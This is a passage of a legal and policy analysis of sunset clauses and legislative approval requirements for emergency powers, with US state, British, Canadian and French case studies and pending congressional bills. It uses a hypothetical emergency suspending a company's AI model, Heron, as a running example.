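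John Ip's *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (2013) compared how sunset clauses in security laws had worked in several countries and found a mixed record. In Canada, two police powers enacted after 11 September, preventive arrest and compulsory questioning, lapsed in 2007 after the House of Commons voted against extending them. Parliament brought them back in 2013. Antonios Kouroutakis defended sunset clauses in *The Constitutional Value of Sunset Clauses* (2017) as a way to keep exceptional powers from becoming normal. A year earlier, though, he and Sofia Ranchordás had compared routinely extending emergency laws without review to pressing the snooze button.

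Statistical studies are scarcer. Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel found that bills in the US Congress of 2007 and 2008 were more likely to become law if they had a sunset clause. If that holds for emergency powers, sunset clauses help pass powers that legislators would otherwise have refused, a drawback their supporters seldom mention. Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov's 2018 study of temporary laws in Israel found that legislators rarely included ways to learn from those laws, such as a duty to collect data before renewal.

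By a rough count, Congress passed 16 laws extending the expiring surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act or section 702. Nine extended them by less than four months each, usually because negotiators had run out of time, and three extended them for between one and five years without changing them. Only four, passed in 2006, 2015, 2018 and 2024, made substantive changes to the powers.

All four reforms came after damaging disclosures. Snowden's was the largest, but the press had revealed warrantless wiretapping shortly before the 2006 law, and newly released court opinions had described improper searches before the laws of 2018 and 2024. Legislators seem to review an expiring power seriously when they have learned something that embarrasses the agencies, and otherwise extend it routinely. The sample is small, and disclosures might have led to reform without a deadline. But Congress took two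 years to reform the bulk collection of phone records and acted only when the power was about to expire, which suggests that the deadline mattered.

Reviews did not always narrow the power. The 2024 law restricted the FBI but also brought more companies under section 702. The number of FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, but not all of that drop was due to the law, which largely wrote into statute procedures that the FBI had already adopted. The FBI may have adopted them partly because it knew the deadline was coming. If so, the sunset had an effect that counting renewals would miss.

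## What happens where an emergency lapses unless the legislature approves it?

Some legislatures, unlike Congress, require the executive to win a vote to keep an emergency going. In Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, Michigan and Kentucky, a governor's emergency or the orders issued under it lapse after 21 to 60 days unless legislators vote to continue them. These rules ended or cut back COVID-19 measures in all four states, which all had a Democratic governor and a Republican legislature at the time. In Britain, Canada and France, the government could normally count on a majority and won every vote that took place.

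| Place | Time limit | Who must approve | What happened | What got round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania (since 2021) | 21 days | Both chambers | COVID-19 and opioid emergencies ended; storm and road emergencies continued | A mask order under ordinary health law |
| Wisconsin | 60 days | Both chambers | First COVID-19 emergency lapsed in May 2020 | New declarations on the same facts |
| Michigan (1976 law) | 28 days | Both chambers | Legislature refused to go past 30 April 2020 | A 1945 law with no time limit |
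| Kentucky (since 2021) | 30 days for the governor's orders | Both chambers | Legislature kept the emergency and ended a school mask rule | A 270-day school board regulation |
| UK, Civil Contingencies Act | 7 days from being put before Parliament, 30 days in all | Both Houses | Ministers did not use it in the pandemic | Public health law |
| UK, Coronavirus Act | Six-monthly votes, two years in all | House of Commons | Commons voted to continue | Lockdown rules rested on a different Act |
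| Canada | A motion within 7 sitting days, 30 days in all | Both Houses | Commons approved; government withdrew before the Senate voted | Nothing |
| France | 12 days | Parliament, by passing a law | Six extensions, 2015 to 2017 | Parliament moved the main powers into ordinary law |

### How Pennsylvania removed the governor's veto

Pennsylvania's old law resembled the original National Emergencies Act. An emergency lasted 90 days, the governor could renew it himself, and the legislature could end it at any time by concurrent resolution. Governor Tom Wolf declared a COVID-19 emergency on 6 March 2020, closed many businesses, and renewed the emergency on 3 June. Six days later both chambers passed a resolution ordering him to end it.

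Wolf asked the Pennsylvania Supreme Court to declare the resolution void. In *Wolf v. Scarnati* (2020), the majority held that the legislature had to send the resolution to him for signature or veto. Pennsylvania's presentment clause is nearly identical to the federal one, and the court had adopted the reasoning of *Chadha* in 1987.

Republican senators argued that an emergency declaration only states a fact, and that a resolution ending it doesn't commit the state to anything. The court answered with a hypothetical regulation requiring every business to buy a fire extinguisher. A resolution cancelling that regulation would be legislation because it would change what businesses had to do, even though it would not require any official to act. Ending the emergency would likewise take away powers that had the force of law. The dissent thought that a legislature delegating unusually broad powers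 for events it cannot foresee should be able to keep an equally unusual check on them. The majority replied that such a check might be wise, but "it is not a constitutional idea under our current Charter".

Republican legislators then set out to change the constitution. The governor's veto had stopped their resolution, but it does not apply to proposed amendments. Voters approved two amendments on 18 May 2021, with just under 52 per cent in favour (Hughes, 2021, *Legislature votes to immediately end Pa.'s coronavirus disaster declaration*). One lets the legislature end or extend an emergency without sending the measure to the governor to sign or veto. The other limits a declaration to 21 days unless both chambers extend it, and after it expires, the governor needs their approval to issue a new one based on "the same or substantially similar facts and circumstances" (50 Constitutions, *Disaster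 emergency declaration and management*).

The legislature ended the COVID-19 emergency on 10 June. By then the general mask order was the only state restriction left. House Republicans had first planned, as the amendments allow, to continue parts of the emergency until October while blocking business closures. Instead they ended all of it and used a separate bill to keep some waivers, including one for telemedicine, until 30 September. Democrats objected that about 600,000 households might lose extra food benefits that depended on the declaration.

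An older emergency, which Wolf had declared over opioid deaths in January 2018, ended that August when the legislature refused to continue it. Wolf had amended it for the fourteenth time in May 2021 (Wolf, 2021). Republicans said legislation and other measures had already achieved many of the emergency's benefits, according to Associated Press' *Pennsylvania allows opioid emergency declaration to lapse* (2021). However, Associated Press' *Pennsylvania lawmakers allow opioid emergency to lapse* (2021) reported that overdose deaths were rising again and that two state agencies lost access to prescription data. Whether or not the decision was right, legislators had to consider what purpose the emergency still served.

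Pennsylvania's legislators have also used the rule to extend emergencies. In September 2021, they unanimously extended the Hurricane Ida emergency on the day it would have expired (Caruso, 2021, *PA General Assembly Votes To Extend Governor's Hurricane Ida Disaster Declaration*).

In June 2023 a tanker fire brought down part of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, and Governor Josh Shapiro's emergency declaration was due to lapse on 3 July. The Keystone reported that the House passed a one-year extension, but the Republican Senate ignored it and passed a shorter one. House leaders had to arrange an emergency committee meeting on the Friday before the deadline so that the House could accept the Senate's version. The emergency almost lapsed because the chambers had passed different texts, even though both wanted it to continue.

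Later resolutions extended the I-95 disaster emergency to 29 May 2024, according to Pennsylvania House Democrats' *I-95 disaster emergency proclamation extended until May*. Traffic had been using temporary lanes since June 2023, but legislators said in the Pennsylvania House of Representatives' *HR279* (2023) that they wanted to keep the state eligible for federal repair money. An approval requirement therefore doesn't guarantee that an emergency ends when the danger does, because legislators have reason to renew a declaration if money or other benefits depend on it.

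### Declaring the same emergency again

Wisconsin law limits a governor's emergency declaration to 60 days unless the legislature extends it by joint resolution, which does not go to the governor. Governor Tony Evers declared a COVID-19 emergency in March 2020, and it lapsed on 11 May without an extension. He declared another on 30 July and a third in September, and kept issuing new ones before the old ones ran out.

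A taxpayer, Jeré Fabick, challenged the second and third declarations. The governor's lawyers defended them partly by arguing that the legislature could revoke an emergency at will. While the case was pending, the legislature revoked one, and Evers declared a new emergency the same day.

In *Fabick v. Evers*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Governor Evers by four votes to three on 31 March 2021. The statute did not expressly forbid a second declaration. But the majority reasoned that if a governor could issue one whenever the first ran out, the 60-day limit would only require the governor to renew, and the legislature's power to revoke would be worthless. The legislature had also declined in 2002 to adopt a model-law clause that would have let the governor renew a public health emergency every 30 days.

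Evers reasonably argued in the alternative that the pandemic had changed between March and September, so each declaration responded to new conditions. The dissenters accepted this, but the majority answered that a governor could always write that the risks had changed a little since last month. The majority admitted that it is not always easy to tell when facts amount to a new emergency, but thought this case was simple because the threat had never gone away.

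Even so, repeated declarations had kept the emergency in force for eight months before the court ruled. Fabick could sue only because state taxpayers had helped pay for the National Guard's deployment. Federal courts rarely let people sue as taxpayers, so a similar challenge to a president would probably have to come from someone an emergency order had directly injured.

Pennsylvania's wording would settle some of these disputes in advance. In the invented case of the Heron model, suppose Congress let the emergency over attacks on hospitals lapse, and the president declared another the next day over attacks on clinics. The facts of the two emergencies would surely be "substantially similar". A new emergency over attacks on water utilities would be harder to classify, because the victims would be different but the model and its dangerous abilities would be the same. Drafters would have to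 specify whether similarity depends on the victims or on the model and its abilities.

The ban also has to allow a new declaration when a similar emergency happens again. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Emergency Proclamations by the Governor* lists two similarly described winter storm declarations, on 23 January and 22 February 2026. A second storm is plainly a new event, but it is less clear what would count as one when the danger is an AI model that stays in use.

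A 1976 Michigan law required the governor to end an emergency after 28 days unless both chambers of the legislature extended it. The legislature extended the COVID-19 emergency to 30 April 2020 but refused to extend it again. Governor Gretchen Whitmer ended the emergency that day and immediately declared it again, relying on both the 1976 law and a 1945 law that had no time limit.

Five months later, the Michigan Supreme Court unanimously held that the 1976 law did not allow this. That alone would not have ended Whitmer's emergency, but four of the seven justices also struck down the 1945 law because they found it delegated too much of the legislature's power. *One Virus, Two Results*, an article in the Kentucky Law Journal, notes that Kentucky's highest court upheld its own governor's powers 41 days later, although the two states' statutes and constitutional provisions were nearly identical.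 If one more Michigan justice had agreed with Kentucky's court, the 28-day limit would have had almost no effect, because Whitmer could have relied on the 1945 law indefinitely.

### Orders that need no emergency

Executives could also issue much the same orders under laws that require no emergency declaration. Within days of the ruling, Michigan's health department replaced many of Whitmer's restrictions under the state's public health code.

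On 31 August 2021, after the legislature had ended Pennsylvania's COVID-19 emergency, acting health secretary Alison Beam ordered everyone in the state's schools to wear masks indoors, citing ordinary disease-control laws. A governor's emergency declaration would have expired after 21 days, but her order was to remain in force until someone terminated it. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Corman, J., et al. v. Beam* (2021) records that parents, schools and the Senate's president sued within three days.

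They won on 10 December. WITF's *Lack of emergency order or regulation doomed mask mandate* (2021) reported that the department had broad authority over disease but could not act "by whim or fiat" without a regulation that allowed a mask mandate. Making such a regulation normally takes legal review and public comment. An emergency declaration could have suspended those steps, but none was still in force. The June vote therefore eventually defeated the school mask order, though the order had by then been in effect for 94 days.

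Wisconsin's Supreme Court reached a similar result on different grounds when it struck down the health department's stay-at-home order in May 2020 and a narrower order in 2021. WPR's *Third time Wisconsin Supreme Court rules against Evers administration's COVID-19 order* explains that the majority thought such orders had to go through a procedure for emergency rules, which needs the legislature's approval.

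These cases show why an approval requirement has to cover the measure as well as the declaration. If the Model Suspension Act made suspensions lapse after 30 days, an official could still try to keep Heron offline with an export-control directive like the one that reached Anthropic's models in June 2026. Nobody would need to declare an emergency, so the Act's 30-day period would never start.

### When legislators are not in session

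Legislators can approve an emergency with a short time limit only if they can meet before the limit runs out. In Kentucky they often could not meet on their own initiative, because the legislature sits for no more than 30 days in odd-numbered years and 60 in even-numbered years, and only the governor can call it back.

In early 2021, Kentucky's legislature limited the governor's emergency orders to 30 days unless it agreed to extend them. Governor Andy Beshear vetoed the limits, but in Kentucky a majority of each chamber's full membership can override a veto. Legislators could therefore take back a power far more easily than Congress can.

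Beshear sued, and a trial judge blocked the new laws. On 21 August, the state supreme court ruled unanimously that the judge should not have blocked them. It did not decide whether the 30-day limit was valid, because the parties had not argued the point fully, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch*. Two justices wrote separately that time limits on the governor's orders raised "serious constitutional questions". One difficulty is that the state constitution lets the governor choose when to call a special session, whereas a 30-day limit may force him to call one.

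Beshear called one for 7 September. In three days the legislature extended the state of emergency to January 2022 and, over his veto, abolished the statewide mask rule for schools. Hoptown Chronicle's *Ky. Supreme Court tells lower court to dissolve injunction blocking laws* reported that the rule had survived the new limits until then because the state school board had issued it as an emergency regulation lasting 270 days. This is probably the best example among the states of what an approval requirement can achieve, because legislators who opposed the governor kept the emergency, which they thought was still needed, and removed the measure they disagreed with.

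Other places require absent legislators to return. Canada's Emergencies Act and Britain's Civil Contingencies Act both provide for recalling Parliament if it isn't sitting when the government uses them. Wisconsin had such a rule in the 1950s, when its emergency law covered only acts of war. In 1959 the legislature replaced that rule with the time limit.

### Where the government controls the votes

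#### Britain

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 has one of the strictest approval rules of any country. Ministers may make emergency regulations on almost any subject, but the regulations lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even if approved, they lapse after 30 days. Ministers can make new ones, but both Houses must vote on those too.

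The government did not use this Act during the pandemic. Ministers argued that they had enough warning to legislate in the ordinary way. They imposed the first English lockdown on 26 March 2020 under a public health law of 1984, which allows 28 days for approval, excluding long recesses. The House of Commons approved the lockdown on 4 May, more than five weeks after it began.

Parliament had meanwhile passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in four sitting days. The Act was to expire after two years, and every six months the Commons had to vote on whether its temporary provisions should continue. If members voted no, ministers would have had to end those provisions within 21 days. The Commons voted to continue by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021.

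In the regular votes, members could only accept or reject the temporary provisions as a whole, including measures on sick pay and video court hearings that few of them opposed. More importantly, a vote against the provisions would not have ended the more contentious lockdown rules, because those rested on the 1984 law.

#### Canada

Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 lets the cabinet declare a public order emergency for 30 days. Within seven sitting days, the government must ask both Houses of Parliament to confirm the declaration, and a vote against it in either House revokes it. Justin Trudeau's government first used the Act on 14 February 2022, against truckers and other protesters who had occupied central Ottawa and blocked border crossings. Banks froze about 280 accounts under the emergency orders.

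The Commons confirmed the emergency on 21 February by 185 votes to 151, with the New Democrats supporting Trudeau's minority Liberal government. Two days later, with the streets clear and the Senate still debating, the government revoked the declaration. Some senators had sharply criticised the declaration, so the prospect of a second vote may have hastened the decision. The government said the emergency was over, which fits the timing equally well.

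The Act also requires a public inquiry after every emergency. In February 2023 the inquiry's judge concluded, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal standard. The Federal Court disagreed in January 2024, holding that the declaration was unreasonable and that some of the measures violated constitutional rights. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the finding of unreasonableness in January 2026. An elected chamber had thus approved an emergency that the courts later found unlawful. Approval can show that a majority supports the government, but members can vote for an emergency without considering whether it meets the statute's conditions.

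#### France

A French law of 1955 lets the government declare a state of emergency by decree, but only Parliament can extend it beyond 12 days. President François Hollande's government declared one on the night of the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015. Within a week the National Assembly voted 551 to 6 to extend it for three months, in a law that also broadened the power to confine suspects to their homes.

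Parliament extended the emergency five more times. On 14 July 2016, Hollande said that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and Parliament then added another six months. Police had also used the emergency for other purposes. Before the Paris climate conference in 2015, officials confined 24 environmental activists to their homes, arguing that protests would divert police from the terrorist threat.

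The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, almost two years after it began. Two days earlier a new counterterrorism law had given officials permanent or renewable versions of its main powers, including searches of homes and limits on suspects' movements. The new versions had more safeguards; searches, for example, now needed a judge's permission. Parliament set several of these powers to expire at the end of 2020, then extended the deadline, and made them permanent in 2021.

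Supporters of the 2017 law could fairly say that Parliament had responded to a lasting danger as legislatures should, by writing ordinary rules for it. Critics replied that repeated use had normalized powers Parliament would have refused in calmer times. Both descriptions fit the French record, and the approval votes don't show which matters more. The votes did ensure that Parliament moved the emergency powers into ordinary law publicly and through legislation.

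### Evidence from many countries

Single cases can't show whether approval rules work in general, so researchers have tried to find out with larger datasets. The best known work is by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, who coded the emergency provisions of constitutions around the world by who can declare an emergency, who must agree, and what powers the executive gains. About nine in ten constitutions have such provisions.

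*Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022) compared these scores with what happened after natural disasters. The more advantages a constitution gave the executive in an emergency, the more people died, even after controlling for the severity of the disaster. This result was unexpected, and the paper suggests the most likely explanation is that governments used disasters as a pretext to increase their power. Human rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

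The second finding gives some support to approval requirements, since needing a legislature's agreement makes it harder for an executive to declare an emergency. But the score for ease of declaration combines several rules, so it provides little evidence about the effect of requiring a new vote every 30 days. The study also covers only constitutions, so it can't measure the effect of a statute like the National Emergencies Act. Causation may also run partly the other way, because rulers who care little for rights may write themselves generous emergency provisions.

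Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2021) examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to decline during a state of emergency, though the crises that lead to emergencies can also damage democracies directly. The finding is a reason to want emergencies to end, but the paper did not test which rules end them.

Magnus Lundgren and colleagues (2020) studied 180 countries in the first months of COVID-19 and found no significant link between the number of deaths and the decision to declare an emergency. Governments were more likely to declare one if their neighbours had, and weak democracies poorly prepared for a pandemic declared them most often. If declarations follow political conditions more closely than the scale of the danger, it makes sense to require someone other than the executive to confirm that the danger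 exists.

None of these studies separates the effect of approval rules from the effect of having a parliamentary or presidential government. In a parliamentary system, the government normally holds office because a majority in the legislature supports it, so members who refused to continue an emergency might bring down a government they had put in power. A president or governor is elected separately and can face a hostile majority for years. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that presidential democracies lost fewer lives in natural disasters than parliamentary ones, but they compared whole systems of government, so their result doesn't show whether approval votes are a real test in either system.

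The American cases suggest that party control explains much of the difference. Pennsylvania had the same constitution and 21-day limit in June 2021, when the House ended the COVID-19 emergency on a party-line vote, and in September, when both chambers unanimously extended the hurricane emergency. None of the four states shows what happens when the governor's own party controls both chambers and the emergency is controversial. The closest available evidence comes from France and Britain, where the legislatures kept voting yes.

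## Could Congress make its approval the condition for continuing an emergency?

Congress could limit national emergencies with the same rule that Pennsylvania and Wisconsin apply to their governors, and members have introduced bills to do so since 2019. A president could still declare an emergency alone and use the powers at once. After a short period, 30 days in most of the bills, the emergency would end unless both chambers passed a joint resolution approving it and the president signed it. A president can now keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators, but under these bills he would need a majority in each chamber.

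### Why the rule is compatible with *Chadha*

Suppose the 30-day rule had been in force when the president declared, on 1 March 2028, the hypothetical emergency over attacks on hospitals. Not counting the day of the declaration, the period would run out at the end of 31 March. If Congress had passed nothing by then, the emergency would end under the limit set by an earlier law, which both chambers had passed and a president had signed. Legislators would not have made any new decision about Northgate or its model, Heron. To continue the emergency, both chambers would have to pass a joint resolution and send it to the president, as *Chadha* requires.

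One objection is that the rule revives the one-chamber veto in another form. The House alone could end the emergency by refusing to approve it, much as it alone undid the decision to let Chadha stay. The practical effect is similar, but either chamber may refuse to pass any bill, for any reason, and the Constitution doesn't treat a refusal as legislation. The House had to act to change the result in Chadha's case, because the law would have let him stay if it had done nothing. Under an approval requirement, the emergency ends under existing law if either chamber does nothing.

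Congress used this method in November 1984, soon after the ruling, when it changed the president's power to reorganise the executive branch so that a plan took effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. That power lapsed within weeks and no president used it in its new form, so the courts never tested it. The 30-day limit on federal control of the Washington police works in a similar way.

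An approval requirement would also limit the president more reliably than a legislative veto if a court struck down part of the statute. After *Chadha*, courts usually removed the veto and left the president's power in place. With an approval requirement, the time limit is part of the power itself, so a court could strike down the special rules for voting on a resolution and the emergency would still end after 30 days unless Congress approved it.

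### The bills

The ARTICLE ONE Act of 2019 became the model for later bills, according to Dayton. The table compares the main proposals since 2024. "IEEPA-only" means the president relies on the sanctions statute and no unrelated emergency power.

| Bill | First period | Renewal | Voting procedure | Existing emergencies | IEEPA-only emergencies | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTICLE ONE Act (H.R. 3988 of 2024) | 30 calendar days | One year | Committees have 10 calendar days; members may add or strike powers | Need approval at next renewal | Exempt | House committee approved it; no floor vote |
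| REPUBLIC Act, as introduced in 2024 | 30 days | 90 days, five years in all | Much the same | Need approval at next renewal; end within five years | Covered | Senate committee rewrote it |
| REPUBLIC Act, as the committee approved it | 30 days | One year, no overall limit | Committees have 10 days; Senate debate limited to 10 hours | Need approval at next renewal | Exempt | Committee vote of 13 to 1; no floor vote |
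| H.R. 3908 of 2025 | 20 session days (Senate) and 20 legislative days (House) | One year, five years in all | Committees have 10 calendar days (Senate) or 7 legislative days (House); no Senate amendments | Need approval at next renewal; end within two or five years | Exempt | In a House subcommittee in June 2026 |

A fifth proposal, the National Security Powers Act of 2021, combined emergency reform with new rules on war and arms sales. Dayton describes it as nearly identical to a House package that included the ARTICLE ONE Act. According to a summary from the office of Sen. Chris Murphy, a sponsor, any activity without Congress's authorisation would automatically lose its funding after a set number of days. Losing funding would matter a great deal for a border wall, but it would have very little effect on an order to keep a model offline, because such an order costs the government almost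 nothing.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 3988* (2024), Congress would approve the emergency and, separately, the powers the president had named. During debate, members could remove a power from the resolution or add one that the president had named but the resolution had left out. Had this procedure existed in 2019, members could have accepted that there was an emergency at the border while refusing to release the military construction money.

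H.R. 3988 would also make clearer what happens to orders already issued. The National Emergencies Act preserves "any action taken" before an emergency ends, which might include the order suspending Heron. The bill preserves only "legal action" and existing penalties and rights. "Legal action" seems to mean lawsuits and prosecutions, so Heron could probably come back online while the government pursued Northgate for any earlier violation. H.R. 3908, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (2025), has no such clause, so Northgate might argue that its fine had lapsed with the emergency.

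All the bills in the table try to stop a president from declaring the same emergency again during the rest of his term if Congress has declined to approve it. The ARTICLE ONE and REPUBLIC Acts apply this ban to "the same circumstances," but H.R. 3908 applies it to "substantially the same circumstances." That wording is closer to Pennsylvania's and harder to evade by describing the facts a little differently.

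H.R. 3908 goes further than the others in limiting what a president may do during an approved emergency. The president could use emergency powers only to address the declared emergency, and could not use them to fund or authorise anything for which Congress had withheld funding or authorisation since the events that prompted the declaration. The bill's sponsors would have to fix a drafting error in its exemption for sanctions, which preserves the law as it stood before the "Congressional Power of the Purse Act", a separate bill first introduced in 2020 that never became law.

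#### Support in committee and silence on the floor

These bills have had unusually broad support. The Senate version of the ARTICLE ONE Act had 18 Republican cosponsors while a Republican was president (Aftergood, 2019, *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"*). A Senate committee approved it in July 2019, and in October nine Republican and six Democratic senators asked their leaders for a floor vote but didn't get one. Supporters then offered the text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in 2020, but the amendment didn't get a vote either.

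The pattern repeated in 2024. On 18 September, a House committee and a Senate committee each approved a bill. The House committee did so by unanimous consent, according to Plural Policy. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Reforming Emergency Powers to Uphold the Balances and Limitations Inherent in the Constitution Act* (2024) records that only Josh Hawley voted against the REPUBLIC Act. The Senate committee printed its report on 19 December, two weeks before that Congress ended, and both bills died.

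Representatives Chip Roy, a Republican, and Steve Cohen, a Democrat, reintroduced the ARTICLE ONE Act on 20 August 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Chip Roy's *Rep. Roy & Rep. Cohen Introduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026) repeats the scheme of H.R. 3988 almost word for word. It will expire on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first, as will H.R. 3908 and a shorter 30-day bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Limiting Emergency Powers Act of 2025* (2025).

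A president could veto a bill requiring congressional approval to continue an emergency, just as a president can now veto a resolution to end one. Congress might have a better chance of enacting the bill if it took effect only after the next presidential election. Members of both parties could then vote without knowing which party's president it would restrain, and the sitting president would have less to lose by signing.

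### The emergencies the bills leave alone

The IEEPA exemption removes most emergencies from the reform. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs counted 43 emergencies in 2024, of which 40 related to IEEPA sanctions. The other three concerned Cuban vessels, Russian vessels and the attacks of 11 September. If the bill had become law that year, those three would have been the only existing emergencies for Congress to consider at their next renewal.

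When Roy and Cohen announced their bill, Cohen complained that an emergency declared under President Carter, evidently the Iran emergency of 1979, was still in effect. But that emergency rests on IEEPA, so the exemptions in H.R. 3988 and in his own H.R. 3908 would cover it, and a president could still renew it every November.

The Senate committee had a reasonable purpose for the exemption, which according to Aftergood was to preserve the president's flexibility in using sanctions. Requiring separate approval for every emergency would also take Senate time. H.R. 3988 allows up to four hours of Senate debate on whether to take up a resolution and ten on the resolution itself. If each of the 47 emergencies in force in June 2026 needed its own resolution, debate could take up to 658 hours a year, though the Senate would rarely use all of that time and could approve uncontroversial sanctions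 quickly.

To prevent evasion, the bills apply the approval requirement if a president combines IEEPA with an unrelated emergency power. This gives a president who wants to avoid a vote a reason to rely on IEEPA alone, even where it fits badly. The tariff emergencies of 2025 are the obvious example, and most of these bills would not have required approval for them. The REPUBLIC Act banned tariffs under IEEPA outright, which had much the same effect as the Supreme Court's later ruling.

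H.R. 3988 and the REPUBLIC Act have another gap, which is easier to close. They keep the existing fast procedure for termination only for emergencies that rest on IEEPA. If Congress approved any other emergency for a year and changed its mind in the second month, members would have no fast way to get a vote on ending it. H.R. 3908 avoids this by giving resolutions to approve and to end an emergency the same fast procedure.

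### Calendar days and session days

Everyone can work out when a period of thirty calendar days ends, but it could run out while Congress is away. Both chambers usually take most of August off, so an emergency declared at the start of the month could lapse before members returned.

The ARTICLE ONE Act has two provisions for when Congress is not sitting. If an attack or another emergency makes it physically impossible for Congress to meet, the 30 days start when it next convenes. If members are merely on holiday, the leaders of the two chambers can recall them, but only if both minority leaders agree. A minority leader who opposed the emergency could therefore help it lapse by withholding consent. The president could get around this, because the Constitution lets him convene both chambers on extraordinary occasions.

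H.R. 3908 instead counts 20 session days in the Senate and 20 legislative days in the House. A session day is a day on which the Senate meets. A legislative day in the House runs from one adjournment to the next, and can last longer than a calendar day if the House recesses overnight without adjourning. Counting this way gives Congress its full time to deliberate, whenever the emergency begins.

But the period gets longer whenever members go home. In 2025 the House held no votes between 19 September and 12 November, a gap of 54 days, and met only for brief formal sessions about twice a week. An emergency declared at the start of that gap would have lasted through it, even if each formal session had counted as a day. The bill doesn't specify whether such sessions count, or what happens if the Senate reaches its twentieth day before the House does.

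Counting legislative days also lets a friendly majority prolong an emergency without voting for it. House leaders could keep members at home, or recess each evening so that one legislative day lasted for weeks. This is a realistic danger, because House majorities of both parties have already set aside deadlines for votes on emergencies. They could not set aside the 30-day limit in H.R. 3988 the same way, because the bill describes only its section on voting procedure as a rule that either chamber can change, and the limit is in a different section. Calendar days seem clearly better, provided the law covers the rare case when Congress cannot meet.

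### Loyal majorities

An approval requirement does little if the president's party controls Congress and approves whatever he declares. The same party held the presidency and both chambers in six of the ten years from 2017 to 2026, usually at the start of a president's term. In February 2025 a Republican Senate voted 52 to 47 against ending President Trump's energy emergency. Most of the 52 would presumably have voted to approve the emergency, and the approval would have lasted a year.

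When the Congressional Budget Office estimated the costs of the 2019 and 2024 proposals, it assumed that Congress would approve most declarations under both. The estimates were not studies of how members behave, but the assumption is plausible because most emergencies are uncontroversial and refusing to approve one can look like indifference to the danger.

Approval might even help a president in court, because he could argue that Congress had endorsed what he was doing, as governments abroad have done after winning a vote. The bills try to limit this effect by providing that a resolution of approval does not grant or change any statutory authority. If the invented Model Suspension Act did not let the president delete Heron's weights, Congress's approval of the emergency would not give him that power.

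Requiring a vote still has some value when the majority is loyal to the president. Members can now support an emergency by doing nothing. If a vote were required, they would have to support it in a recorded vote on a known date, with the president's report on how long he expected it to last and which powers he planned to use.

### Refusal without a vote

An emergency could also lapse while the country still needs it, and the bills reduce this risk with deadlines. Under H.R. 3988, a Senate committee has 10 calendar days to act on the resolution. After that, the committee is discharged and any senator can move to take the resolution up. A minority cannot block it by prolonging debate. The House committee also has 10 calendar days, and members can move to consider the resolution from the third legislative day afterwards. For the emergency of 1 March 2028, both chambers could vote by the middle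 of the month.

A majority could still prevent a vote, because each chamber keeps the right to change its own rules. Under current law, leaders who switched off the procedure would protect an emergency from a vote to end it. Under an approval requirement, the same step would end the emergency, and no member would have to go on record against it. House members also get only one motion to take up a given resolution, so if that motion failed, the House would normally not vote on the resolution.

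The two chambers might also both want to continue the emergency but disagree on how. Under H.R. 3988, the Senate could strike a power the House had approved, and the bill sets no deadline for resolving the difference. Pennsylvania's emergency over the collapsed motorway nearly ended for a similar reason. H.R. 3908 bars amendments in the Senate but creates another obstacle, because it seems to forbid the House from taking up a list of powers until a resolution approving the emergency itself has become law. If so, Congress would need to enact two laws within the 20 days.

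The harm from a lapse depends on what happens during it. A one-day lapse could undo years of sanctions, while a hurricane emergency that lapsed for a day would mostly delay some payments. A lapse over Heron would probably fall between the two, since Northgate might keep the model offline while the attacks continued. Congress could reduce the danger by allowing a single extension of perhaps a week if one chamber has approved the emergency and the other hasn't yet voted. The extension would have to be in the original statute and happen automatically, because a vote by one chamber to grant it would raise the problem in *Chadha* again.

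### Ackerman's rising supermajorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, thought repeated extensions should need more than a simple majority. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September, he proposed letting the president act alone for a week or two while Congress deliberated. A majority could then continue the emergency for about two months. The next two months would need 60 per cent of the vote, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent.

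Ackerman reasoned that a shocked public may need extraordinary measures for a time, and that a president's party will rarely refuse them. But few parties hold 60 per cent of a legislature, and almost none holds 80. A president who knows he will soon need opposition votes has a reason to use his powers in ways the opposition can accept. Ackerman also wanted opposition members to hold the majority on the committees that oversee an emergency, so that they would have the information to judge it. South Africa's constitution has a milder version of his rule, under which a majority of the National Assembly can extend an emergency once and later extensions need 60 per cent.

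The scheme separates emergencies quite well when applied to past votes in Congress. In July 2023 more than 92 per cent of the House members who voted supported keeping each of the five sanctions emergencies, so all five would have met even the highest threshold in the House. The border emergency would have failed at the first vote. The energy emergency would have survived the first Senate vote, with about 53 per cent, but failed at the second unless some Democrats changed sides.

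Ackerman's timetable would have been risky during COVID-19. The emergency declared in March 2020 would have needed 80 per cent approval in each chamber to continue from about the end of September. As few as 21 senators or 88 representatives could therefore have ended it that winter, when more Americans were dying of the disease than at any earlier point. They might have demanded something unrelated in exchange for their votes.

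The scheme would also be fragile in the United States. Congress cannot stop a later Congress from passing an ordinary law by simple majority, so a majority smaller than 80 per cent could extend the emergency by statute with the president's signature. Each chamber could adopt the higher thresholds in its own rules, but could drop them just as easily. Only a constitutional amendment would make them binding, and amending the federal constitution is far harder than amending Pennsylvania's.

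### Posner and Vermeule's reply

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, doubt that any such scheme can work. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that legislatures are poorly placed to review emergencies because the executive has most of the information and can act first. Legislators also gain little from careful oversight, and in a crisis they tend to give the president what he asks for. On this view, the National Emergencies Act was bound to become a formality, and a law requiring Congress's approval would become one too.

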